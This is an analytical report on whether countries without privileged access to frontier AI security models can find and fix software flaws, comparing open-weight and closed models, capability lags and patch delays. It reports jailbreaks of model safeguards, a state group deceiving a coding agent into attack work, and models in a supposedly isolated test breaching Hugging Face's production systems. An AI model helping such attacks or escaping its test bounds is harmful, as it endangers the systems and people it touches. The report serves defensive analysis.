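**Commercial failure** is possible because the leading developers spend far more than they earn and depend on investors' confidence. Woodward and Rogoyski expect another company to buy a failing developer, but they also expect its costs and pace of improvement to change. Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May, did not look close to failure. A smaller supplier whose security product relies on one of these models could be more fragile, and an operator that buys the product depends on both the supplier and the model's developer.

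### What a contract could cover

Customers who lost Fable 5 in June usually had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Ordinary continuity plans assume that the supplier has failed and can fix the problem. In this case the service worked, but the law forbade the supplier to provide it. HSF Kramer advises companies to review their contracts and contingency plans for this possibility. How much a review helps depends on the cause of the interruption.

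| Cause | What a contract could secure | What it could not secure |
|---|---|---|
| Export order | Immediate notice, a refund, return of data, use of any model the order leaves out | Continued use of the banned model |
| Government approval of customers | A duty to request approval for the customer | The government's consent |
| Developer's own terms | Reasons, an appeal, notice before filters change | Protection from every emergency suspension |
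| Shortage of computing power | Reserved capacity and compensation | Capacity that does not exist |
| Commercial failure | Time to move, and duties that pass to a buyer | Continued improvement of the model |

Buyers have the best chance of negotiating over the developer's terms and computing capacity, because the developer controls both. A single water company is unlikely to get more than the standard terms, but a ministry that buys for a whole sector might. A private company can't promise what the US government will do, so only an agreement between governments could address that.

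A customer might instead ask the developer to deposit a copy of the weights abroad, to be released to the customer if the service ends. This could help after a bankruptcy, if the customer had the machines and staff to run the model. It would be much less reliable against an export order, because sending weights abroad is the clearest case of an export and the Commerce Department could require a licence for the deposit.

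## Can openly available models find the same flaws?

Openly available models can find many of the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous. By October 2026, open-weight models were also finding new flaws in real software with few false alarms. The most often quoted experiments date from April and show less, because the researchers gave the models code already known to be flawed.

These experiments measure three abilities that are easy to confuse:

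- **Detection** is recognising a flaw in a piece of code that someone has already picked out.
- **Discovery** is finding a flaw in a whole codebase with no clue about where to look.
- **Exploitation** is turning a known flaw into a working attack.

A national auditor mostly needs discovery, because nobody knows in advance which part of a tax or hospital system is flawed. Detection still matters because every search ends with a model reading a short stretch of code, and a model that can't recognise the flaw there won't find it in a larger search either.

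### AISLE's test of eight models

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, the security company AISLE had repeated part of the work with cheap models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes giving code from Anthropic's examples to eight models, most of them open-weight. The main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview autonomously exploited this flaw to take complete control of a server without logging in.

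The flawed FreeBSD function copies login data from the network into a space with 96 bytes left, without checking that the data fits. A sender can supply up to 400 bytes, so up to 304 can overflow into memory that controls what the program does next. Fort gave eight models this function on its own, told them that the data came from the network, and asked each to assess the code in a single request, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, a small OpenAI model that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

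The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to find. A model has to detect a missing check, work out how very large numbers wrap around in a comparison, and trace the consequences to a crash. Fort's prompt included a hint to consider wraparound. GPT-OSS-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, reconstructed the whole chain and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had made. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, reconstructed most of it. Fort graded the other six between B+ and F, and one of them labeled the code robust.

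Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model", meaning the harness and the expertise built into it. He acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on how well the models could search a full codebase without hints.

AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a competing product that uses several models to find and repair flaws. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* warns buyers that relying on one expensive service is "geopolitically risky". AISLE has also announced that it is joining Cohere, a Canadian AI developer whose chief executive wants democracies to stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers, according to Fortune (2026).

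### The problem of false alarms

A reader, Chase Brower, soon found a gap in the test by giving GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran seven models on the repaired code. Six of them had three runs each and wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of those 18 runs. The seventh had one run and was also wrong, bringing the total to 13 false reports in 19 runs. In most of these reports, the models claimed that the length of the data could be negative, which is impossible for that type of number.

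An error rate like this would make a detector almost useless on a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a real flaw. If a detector catches all 10 but also flags two thirds of the 9,990 sound functions, it raises 6,660 false alarms, and only about 0.15% of its alerts are real. If a specialist needs half an hour to check each alert, checking them all takes about two years of full-time work.

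The two-thirds error rate matches Fort's 12 of 18 and is close to the 13 of 19 (68%), but it is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code. All 19 runs used the same function, and a freshly repaired function is hard to judge because it still looks like the flawed one. But even a detector with a 5% error rate would produce about 500 false alarms for 10 real flaws. For half of its alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only one sound function in a thousand.

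Adding a second stage to check each alert helps far more than modestly improving the detector. The table's figures are for a hypothetical check that keeps 90% of real flaws and rejects 99% of false alarms.

| Setup | Real flaws kept | False alarms left | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 10 | 6,660 | 0.15% |
| One check | 9 | 67 | 12% |
| Two independent checks | 8 | 1 | About 90% |

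Two checks by the same model are hard to make independent, because the model may repeat its mistake. For memory errors, running the program is a more independent second check. Each check also rejects some real flaws, so an auditor has to choose between a short list and a complete one.

Choosing a better model for the check isn't straightforward either. GPT-OSS-120b was the only model that judged the repaired FreeBSD function correctly every time. But another of Fort's tests used a few lines of Java that look vulnerable but are safe, and GPT-OSS-120b failed it while the smaller GPT-OSS-20b passed.

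### What the harness changes

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more realistic test with two closed models that anyone could pay for, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Vidoc, which also sells security software, ran them in opencode, an open-source coding agent. The model first read a file and planned how to divide it into parts. A separate agent then searched each part for flaws and could read other files to check whether a suspected flaw was real.

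Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, as well as a flaw in the encryption library Botan that could make a program trust a forged certificate. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, again in all three runs. Neither model fully reproduced the FFmpeg flaw or one in wolfSSL, another encryption library. The report from the closest wolfSSL run identified a missing check in the right place but gave the wrong explanation of why it mattered. A maintainer who relied on that report might have repaired the wrong thing.

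Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, got much worse results in the same month. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models an entire file and simply asked them to find the vulnerability, running the test eight times for each model. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in two runs. When Semgrep narrowed the task to the flawed function, both models identified the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs, and Opus 4.6 got at least two of the three elements of the OpenBSD flaw each time.

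Opus 4.6 scored 3 out of 3 on the OpenBSD file in Vidoc's harness and 0 out of 8 in Semgrep's test. The two tests used different prompts and grading, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Vidoc's harness divided the file into parts, which probably explains much of the gap. Auditors can use the same method without anyone's permission.

Semgrep's failures also don't prove that these models would fail in a serious search. Anthropic made about a thousand runs when it searched OpenBSD. A model that finds a flaw once in a hundred runs will miss it in all eight attempts 92% of the time, but it will very probably find it at least once in a thousand runs.

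However, neither company tested the whole discovery process, because both started with the file that contained the flaw. The FreeBSD kernel, the core of the system, has about 35,000 files. Vidoc kept the cost of each file below $30, but even at $10 per file, searching the whole kernel this way would cost $350,000. A harness for a large codebase therefore has to use a much cheaper model or choose carefully which files to search.

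### AISLE's reply

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection about isolated code with nano-analyzer, AISLE's simple open-source scanner. A cheap model writes a short briefing on each file and searches the file for flaws. It then reviews every finding over several rounds, in which it can search the rest of the code for evidence but can't run the program.

Fort ran the scanner on all 7.5 million lines of the FreeBSD kernel, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours, and all the experiments that weekend cost less than $100. Hundreds of findings survived the review. Fort examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants, and several proved to be real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some, and their security team began investigating a memory error that had been in the code for about 26 years.

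The scan is good evidence that a cheap public model can find flaws in a large codebase without hints about where they are. It is weaker evidence about open-weight models, because GPT-5.4-nano is closed. Fort also tested three open-weight and three closed models on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw. Together, the six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired version.

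In the example of 10,000 functions, these rates would leave about 7 real flaws and 555 false alarms, so about 1.3% of alerts would be real. That share is roughly nine times higher than with the detector alone, but the list of alerts is still long. The true number of false alarms is probably higher, since Fort counted only reports of that one flaw and ignored any others about the same file.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar measured this wider problem by running the same scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. One model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, produced 30 findings. After reading them all, clearbluejar found only one real defect, which was not the flaw Mythos had found. When clearbluejar scanned the flawed file again, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further runs. Testing a model once can therefore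 be very misleading.

clearbluejar then added a stage that made the same model check whether an attacker could actually reach each suspected flaw. This cut the 30 findings to 5. In separate runs, the new stage kept the known FreeBSD flaw all five times. The researcher spent about $12 on the whole project, including failed attempts.

AISLE's strongest evidence is its record in live projects, where maintainers have accepted its findings. The objection that AISLE only recognises flaws someone else has found doesn't apply to these. Since mid-2025, its commercial system has found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, including all 12 fixed in one release. It had also found five in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, before a scan with Mythos in May found only one minor flaw there. AISLE's system later found six more in the repaired code.

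This record shows that a company can make important discoveries without Mythos, but it doesn't show that a country could do the same with open-weight models alone. AISLE used a mixture of models, including some from Anthropic, and its commercial system differs from the free scanner it released. Fort expects the free scanner to miss most of the company's OpenSSL findings, and he did not report that it had rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. A country without privileged access could buy AISLE's product, but would then depend on the company.

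### Later evidence from whole codebases

Open-weight models improved considerably during 2026. In *SoK*, researchers at NIST and universities in France and the United States reviewed results on real software separately from results on prepared tests (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). They found that AI agents had discovered, confirmed and repaired real vulnerabilities without human intervention by October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

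In April 2026, Google's Chrome team confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent running on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. In October, researchers used a published harness with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, on a company's production code, and 94.5% of its reports were true. By comparison, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed. The two figures come from different code, so they don't show that DeepSeek is better, and neither measures how many flaws the model missed. But open-weight models clearly don't always produce as many false alarms as in AISLE's April test.

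In the review, Mythos Preview was still the only model to reach expert accuracy in code that specialists and fuzzers had examined for years, at least in public evidence from real software. This advantage may matter less for a country's own systems than for OpenBSD or Firefox. A regional hospital's booking system has probably never had that kind of scrutiny, so ordinary models should be able to find more of its flaws. The advantage matters more for the operating systems and encryption libraries that such a system relies on.

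The results also vary with the type of flaw. Some websites let a user read another person's records by changing a number in a request. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, an open-weight model found more of these flaws than Mythos, with fewer false alarms, for $4.29 a run. The comparison was uneven because Mythos was searching for many kinds of flaw at once and Semgrep graded Mythos's answers by a different method. Still, these flaws could expose patients' or taxpayers' data, and using the open-weight model to find them required no special access.

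A country can also start from an existing harness. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch flaws automatically. It ended in August 2025, and the finalists released their systems as open source. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, which let them score the systems precisely but made the task somewhat artificial.

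By February 2026, one finalist's system, FuzzingBrain, had led to 62 vulnerability reports for live software, and maintainers had fixed 36 of the flaws, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues collected. In June, the security company RunSybil reported that it had reproduced top results from the contest for $600 using generally available models. The finalists relied largely on closed American models, so an auditor who wants to be independent would have to substitute an open-weight model and measure the results again.

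### From finding a flaw to proving that it matters

Exploiting a flaw is harder than finding it because the attacker must reach the flawed code, control what happens when it fails, and get past the system's other protections. In the FreeBSD case, the full attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the flaw left room for only about 304. Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. When Fort described the size limit to the smaller models, none of them proposed this. Several suggested plausible alternatives, such as a much shorter attack that first gains administrator rights, but Fort did not try them.

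FreeBSD may also be a poor example of what only Mythos could do. Two common protections were missing at that point in the code, which made an attack easier. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a strongly critical commentary, reports that someone had built a working exploit with Opus 4.6 before Anthropic's announcement.

On harder targets, the gap between open-weight and closed models was wide in the spring. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could trigger 344 known flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel, which is easier than carrying out a complete attack. GPT-5.5 succeeded with 58% of them, while GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, managed only 13. Its successor, GLM 5.3, came out in August and developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts in Anthropic's own test on browser engines, compared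 with 14% for Mythos Preview. The two tests are too different to measure the improvement precisely, but by the autumn an open-weight model was close to matching what had been Mythos Preview's most distinctive skill, developing exploits.

Fort argues that defenders seldom need a complete exploit, because their main work is finding, sorting and fixing flaws. This is mostly right, but a working exploit is the most convincing proof that an alert is real. Semgrep points out that an auditor who discards every alert without a working exploit will miss real flaws. Where a crash can't serve as proof, as with a flaw in a payment system's rules, the auditor has to show that a forbidden transfer goes through.

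Auditors with privileged access still need to do this checking. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), security vendors got the best results when experienced researchers checked what the models found. The testing company XBOW considered Mythos extremely powerful for reading source code but less powerful for validating exploits. It also found that Mythos sometimes overstated how much a flaw mattered in practice.

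The filters on public closed models can block this step, so an auditor without privileged access may have to search for flaws with a closed model and confirm them with an open-weight model on the auditor's own machines.

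## How far behind are the models a country can run itself?

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones at security work and about three months behind on general benchmarks. How much this lag harms a country depends on who is attacking it and how quickly it fixes the flaws it finds.

### The measurements

Researchers usually estimate the lag by finding the first closed model that scored as high as an open-weight model on a test, then counting the months between their releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI first gave them 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what a compiled program does, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well as the best closed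 models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

AISI then used cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. However, only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, the level closest to finding flaws that have survived years of review. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

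The same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), compared it with the newest closed models instead of looking for an older match, and the gap was wide:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that took full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
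| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |

The exploit result is the clearest of the three, although all 41 tasks concerned a single program, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary user would have got less help from those models than the testers did.

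The gap in exploitation then shrank quickly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's results for its own model, GLM-5.3, released in August. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed only those two at developing exploits.

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many security tests into one index. In October, Barry used this index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to place GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been in the spring. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists GLM-5.3 at 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models in October had 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

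Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability with an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. A country that avoids Chinese models for political reasons is further behind, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days.

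### Why the figures differ

The estimates differ partly because the researchers stop counting at different points. Raschka counted 93 days up to the date of his calculation, but the lag was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. A lag measured his way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI also counted past the release date, up to October, two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Counting to that release would give four to five months, in line with AISI's figure.

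The size of the gap also depends on which ability is measured. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind on this measure when its weights came out, compared with two months on Raschka's general index.

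*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, from The Decoder, suggests that distillation may explain such differences. A developer can copy general skills from a closed model's answers, but gets few examples of the attacks that safeguards block. But when CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2, the model was further behind in general ability, where it matched closed models from December 2025, than in security, where it matched those from February 2026. A government therefore can't reliably work out one lag from the other.

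Public tests may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test.

None of these estimates covers unreleased models. Outsiders can test only what a developer gives them, and they date a model from its release, although the developer had it earlier. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. A country's own model therefore probably lags the best one in existence by more than any published figure, but how much more is unknown.

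The estimates also assume that the country can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even compressed to half a byte each, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office computer has. For smaller models that fit on consumer graphics cards, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of up to a year, based on data from August 2025.

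### How much ability six months represents

A six-month lag matters more when the leading models improve quickly. AISI measures their progress by the length of task a model can finish on its own 80% of the time, with length normally defined as the time a human expert would need. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months.

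If the length of task a model can handle doubles every *d* months, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as a model that is *L* months behind. For a lag of six months, the ratio is 1.7 at the slower pace and 2.4 at the faster one. So when the best closed model can finish a ten-hour task, the open-weight model can finish a task of about six hours at the slower pace or four at the faster one. At the faster pace, a four-month lag gives a ratio of 1.8 and a seven-month lag gives 2.8.

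This calculation assumes that progress is steady and that open-weight models follow the same curve as closed ones. The first assumption is doubtful, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, and AISI was unsure whether progress had sped up again. If it had, a six-month lag would mean a larger gap. The ratio also compares task lengths, so a model that handles tasks 2.4 times as long won't necessarily find 2.4 times as many flaws.

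Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) made a similar calculation with data on general tasks and found a lag of 4.4 months and a ratio of 1.74. It concluded that either kind of model can do tasks that take less than eight hours. Much security work is shorter than that, such as reading a single file or checking one suspected flaw. The difference matters more for long chains of steps, such as an attack through a whole network.

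### When does a lag harm a defender?

What matters to a defender is exposure, the time from when an attacker can find a flaw to when the defender has found and patched it. Suppose a country's tax software contains a serious flaw, and call month 0 the time when the best publicly available closed model first becomes able to find it. The example below rests on these assumptions:

- Open-weight models become able to find the flaw in month 6.
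- The defender starts searching as soon as its model is good enough, and takes one month to find the flaw and two to confirm and repair it.
- A state with its own frontier models has one that can find the flaw three months before month 0. This number is only illustrative, since outsiders don't know the real one.

A defender with only open-weight models finishes in month 9, and one with the best closed model finishes in month 3. Each defender's exposure is the month they finish minus the month in which the attacker can find the flaw.

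| Attacker | Can find the flaw in | Exposure with open-weight models only | Exposure with the best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to open-weight models | Month 6 | 3 months | None |
| Misusing a closed model | Month 0 | 9 months | 3 months |
| State with its own frontier models | Month −3 | 12 months | 6 months |

**An attacker limited to open-weight models** gets the same tools as the defender at the same time. The defender is exposed for the three months it takes to search for flaws and repair them. With the closed model, it could have finished three months before the attacker could start. These attackers face few obstacles. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security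 emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to manage teams of hacking agents on privately run models, where no supplier can monitor what they do.

**An attacker misusing a closed model** has the full six-month advantage over a defender who has only open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a September 2025 case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group convinced Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and the group got into a few of them. Nine months is probably close to the worst case, because safeguards slow such attackers down. In Anthropic's tests, the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with safeguards. The defender can also use the public closed model to search its own code, which would reduce the exposure to about three months. A country that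 can't send its code to an American company doesn't have this option.

When the attacker is **a state with its own frontier models**, a defender with privileged access is still exposed. In the example, that access cuts the exposure from twelve months to six, but can't eliminate it while the state has a better model than anyone can buy. Few states are in this position, since the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI.

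Slow repairs can add more exposure than the lag does. If confirming and repairing the flaw takes twelve months instead of two, a defender with open-weight models is exposed for 13, 19 or 22 months, depending on the attacker. Access to the best closed model would shorten that by six months in each case, while returning to two-month repairs would shorten it by ten. Twelve months is plausible for some critical systems. An executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* said that owners rarely patch older cameras, access controls and building systems, and often don't know what they have. Repairs may also be getting slower in general. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October that strained the specialists who respond to them.

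The example leaves out attackers who don't have to discover the flaw themselves, against whom only fast patching helps. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from these fixes, and it produced working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each.

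### Are trailing models good enough?

In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned about the pace of AI. They wrote that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026), and urged governments and businesses to prepare quickly (CBS News, *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*). The warning came while Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were suspended.

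Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities from malicious users, and agreed. If they are right, restricting closed models gives defenders only a few months' head start. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

There are good arguments that trailing models are good enough for most defensive work. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI-assisted attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which a defender can find without the best model. The lag makes no difference to flaws that open-weight models can already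 find, because those flaws remain only until the defender searches for them and fixes them.

Open-weight models are also cheaper, so an auditor can run them more often. For tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 would cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28 at the developers' advertised prices. At those prices, an auditor could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Real costs may differ because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. Extra attempts help a lot with flaws that a model finds occasionally, but not with flaws it never finds.

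An incident in July offers some support for both sides. OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company thought was an isolated test, found an unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face then fended off the attack with the help of weaker, open-weight models, though it took considerable effort, The Decoder reported.

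The reply to these arguments is that open-weight models give a country a minimum level of defence, not parity with the best attackers. Nobody can withdraw a model that runs on the country's own machines, so the country's audits never have to fall below that level. However, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender's model missed, and an auditor can't tell from a clean report whether the code is sound or the model was too weak to find the problem.

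The minimum is probably adequate for software that has never had a thorough search, but it is less adequate for a national payment system that specialists have examined for years and that a foreign state has reason to attack. Privileged access could shorten such a system's exposure by months. Without it, auditors can search the most important code again whenever a clearly better open-weight model comes out, as happened in June, July, August and November 2026.

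## Do the fixes reach countries without access?

Fixes for widely used software reach countries without access to the best models, though often late. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Ghana can install the same update as one in Ohio. Leaving American organisations to find the flaws and installing their fixes works for browsers and operating systems that update themselves. It works badly for equipment that people update slowly, and not at all for software that nobody abroad has a reason to examine.

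### From a private report to an installed patch

Suppose a member of Project Glasswing finds a flaw in an encryption library. A manufacturer has built the library into a blood analyser, and a hospital in another country uses the analyser. The repair reaches the hospital in five steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the library's maintainers, usually after specialists have checked that it is real. This check can take a while, and outside specialists had reviewed only a small share of Mythos Preview's findings when Anthropic announced the model.
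2. The maintainers reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is. Some reports turn out to be wrong, and independent firms could not confirm roughly one in ten of the Mythos Preview findings they assessed.
3. The maintainers write a patch and test that it doesn't break the products that depend on the library.
4. They release the new version with a public notice about the flaw. The hospital still has nothing to install, because the analyser's manufacturer first has to build the new library into its own software, test it and release an update.
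5. The hospital installs the update, if it knows that it owns an affected device and can find a time when the laboratory can do without it.

The delay after the public notice is the most dangerous because attackers no longer have to discover the flaw themselves. Anyone can compare the old code with the new, and the changed lines show where the mistake was. If the maintainers added a check on the length of a message, an attacker knows to send a message that is too long. Models have made this comparison easy, as the attacks that GLM-5.3 built from Firefox's published fixes showed.

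A patch can therefore increase the danger for an organisation that installs it late. To use invented numbers, suppose that before the notice, an attacker has a 1% chance each month of finding the flaw and using it against a particular hospital. After the notice, the chance rises to 10% a month until the hospital installs the patch.

| What happens | Chance of an attack through this flaw within a year |
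|---|---|
| Nobody finds and publishes the flaw | 11% |
| Hospital installs the patch after one week | 2% |
| Hospital installs it after five weeks | 11% |
| Hospital installs it after six months | 47% |
| Hospital doesn't install it that year | 72% |

With these assumptions, publication helps hospitals that patch within about five weeks and harms slower ones. Withholding the notice would not protect the slower ones for long, because attackers' models are improving and would raise the monthly risk even without a notice. WannaCry followed the same pattern, reaching English hospitals about two months after Microsoft released the patch.

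### Firefox, curl and the queue for repairs

Firefox is close to the best case, because its developers control both the repair and an automatic update system. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox With Claude Mythos Preview* (Grinstead et al., 2026) describes Mozilla's work with the model. The *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, a reading list kept by the writer Gwern, summarizes the result as more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. Firefox users everywhere could benefit without access to Mythos. A ministry that tests each browser update for a month before installing it would benefit less, and attackers could use the published fixes to build attacks against it in the meantime.

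In curl, the data-transfer tool, by contrast, Mythos found only one minor flaw, while AISLE's system found several others both before and after that scan. So a scan by the strongest model did not show that the code was safe, and AISLE, a company outside Project Glasswing, contributed more repairs than Mythos did. A country that relies on shared fixes benefits from all these searches, whether or not the searcher has privileged access.

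Finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. Over 99% of Mythos Preview's finds had no patch when Anthropic announced the model in April. This overstates how slow maintainers were, because many had probably not yet received a report. By June, the initial partners had found an average of about 200 serious flaws each. Anthropic did not say in its June announcement how many they had repaired, but it described verifying, disclosing and patching as the new bottleneck. By February 2026, maintainers had fixed 58% of the flaws reported by FuzzingBrain, the system from DARPA's contest, which gives a rough idea of how repairs proceed on a smaller scale.

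Much of this work falls on open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two open-source security programmes through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It set aside up to 25 times that total for usage of its Mythos Preview model. This comparison slightly understates the support for fixing flaws, since partners also use the model to write patches and to check new code before release. By June, the company planned to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. It was also working to make its reports easier for maintainers to sort.

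The volume of reports also weakens coordinated disclosure, as Brockmeier describes in *LLM-Driven Security Reports Disrupt Coordinated Disclosure* (2026). An agreed period of silence protects users only while few people know about the flaw. If several people with similar models find it in the same week, a maintainer who takes three months to patch it may no longer be ahead of attackers.

Countries without access have little influence over this queue. Maintainers and finders start with severe flaws in popular products, so a flaw in a small library that matters mainly to one country's land registry may go unfixed for a long time. Meanwhile, the registry can't take precautions because it doesn't know the flaw has been reported.

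### What shared patches leave out

Nobody abroad will search software that a government wrote for itself. A tax agency's code has one owner and often no outside users, so a flaw in it remains until the agency or an attacker finds it. The British government found previously unknown weaknesses when it audited its own published code. Anthropic's choice of partners widens this gap because it favoured code that very large numbers of people depend on.

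Manufacturers issue patches for the controllers that run pumps, turbines and production lines, but an operator may have to stop the plant to install one, and a faulty update could interrupt the service it was meant to protect. Operators therefore have good reasons to wait for planned maintenance, which may be many months away.

Discontinued products may not get a patch, and a public notice can put their owners at greater risk. If a manufacturer fixes a flaw in the current version of a device and the old version contains the same code, an attacker can use the notice to attack the old version. The owner can only isolate or replace the device.

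Vendors also cannot fix flaws in an organisation's local configuration, such as the route to other users' data that a model found in AISI's cloud platform. Each organisation sets up its accounts, permissions and network connections differently, so nobody else can find or repair such a route through a general update. A country has to audit these systems itself or pay someone to do it.

### Is repair the real bottleneck?

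A serious argument against focusing on new flaws is that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. A hospital that left a two-month-old patch uninstalled would have gained nothing from a list of zero-days. On this view, a country should spend its money on knowing what equipment it has, installing updates and replacing old devices, none of which requires a frontier model.

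This is right for an organisation that takes a year to install patches. In the earlier example of a flaw in tax software, faster repairs shortened the exposure by more than the best closed model did. But the argument is based on past intrusions, in which attackers tried default passwords and old flaws partly because finding new flaws required rare skills. If models make new flaws easy to find, as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD suggests, attackers will have less reason to use old ones. So far, though, AI-assisted attacks have mostly used familiar weaknesses.

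Repair is also the bottleneck mainly for organisations that have already searched for weaknesses. Mozilla had a long list of bugs to fix because it had used a strong model on its code. A ministry that has never examined its payroll system doesn't yet know what to repair. The British audit was quick and cheap, and the teams repaired every critical weakness they found, so the missing step there was discovery.

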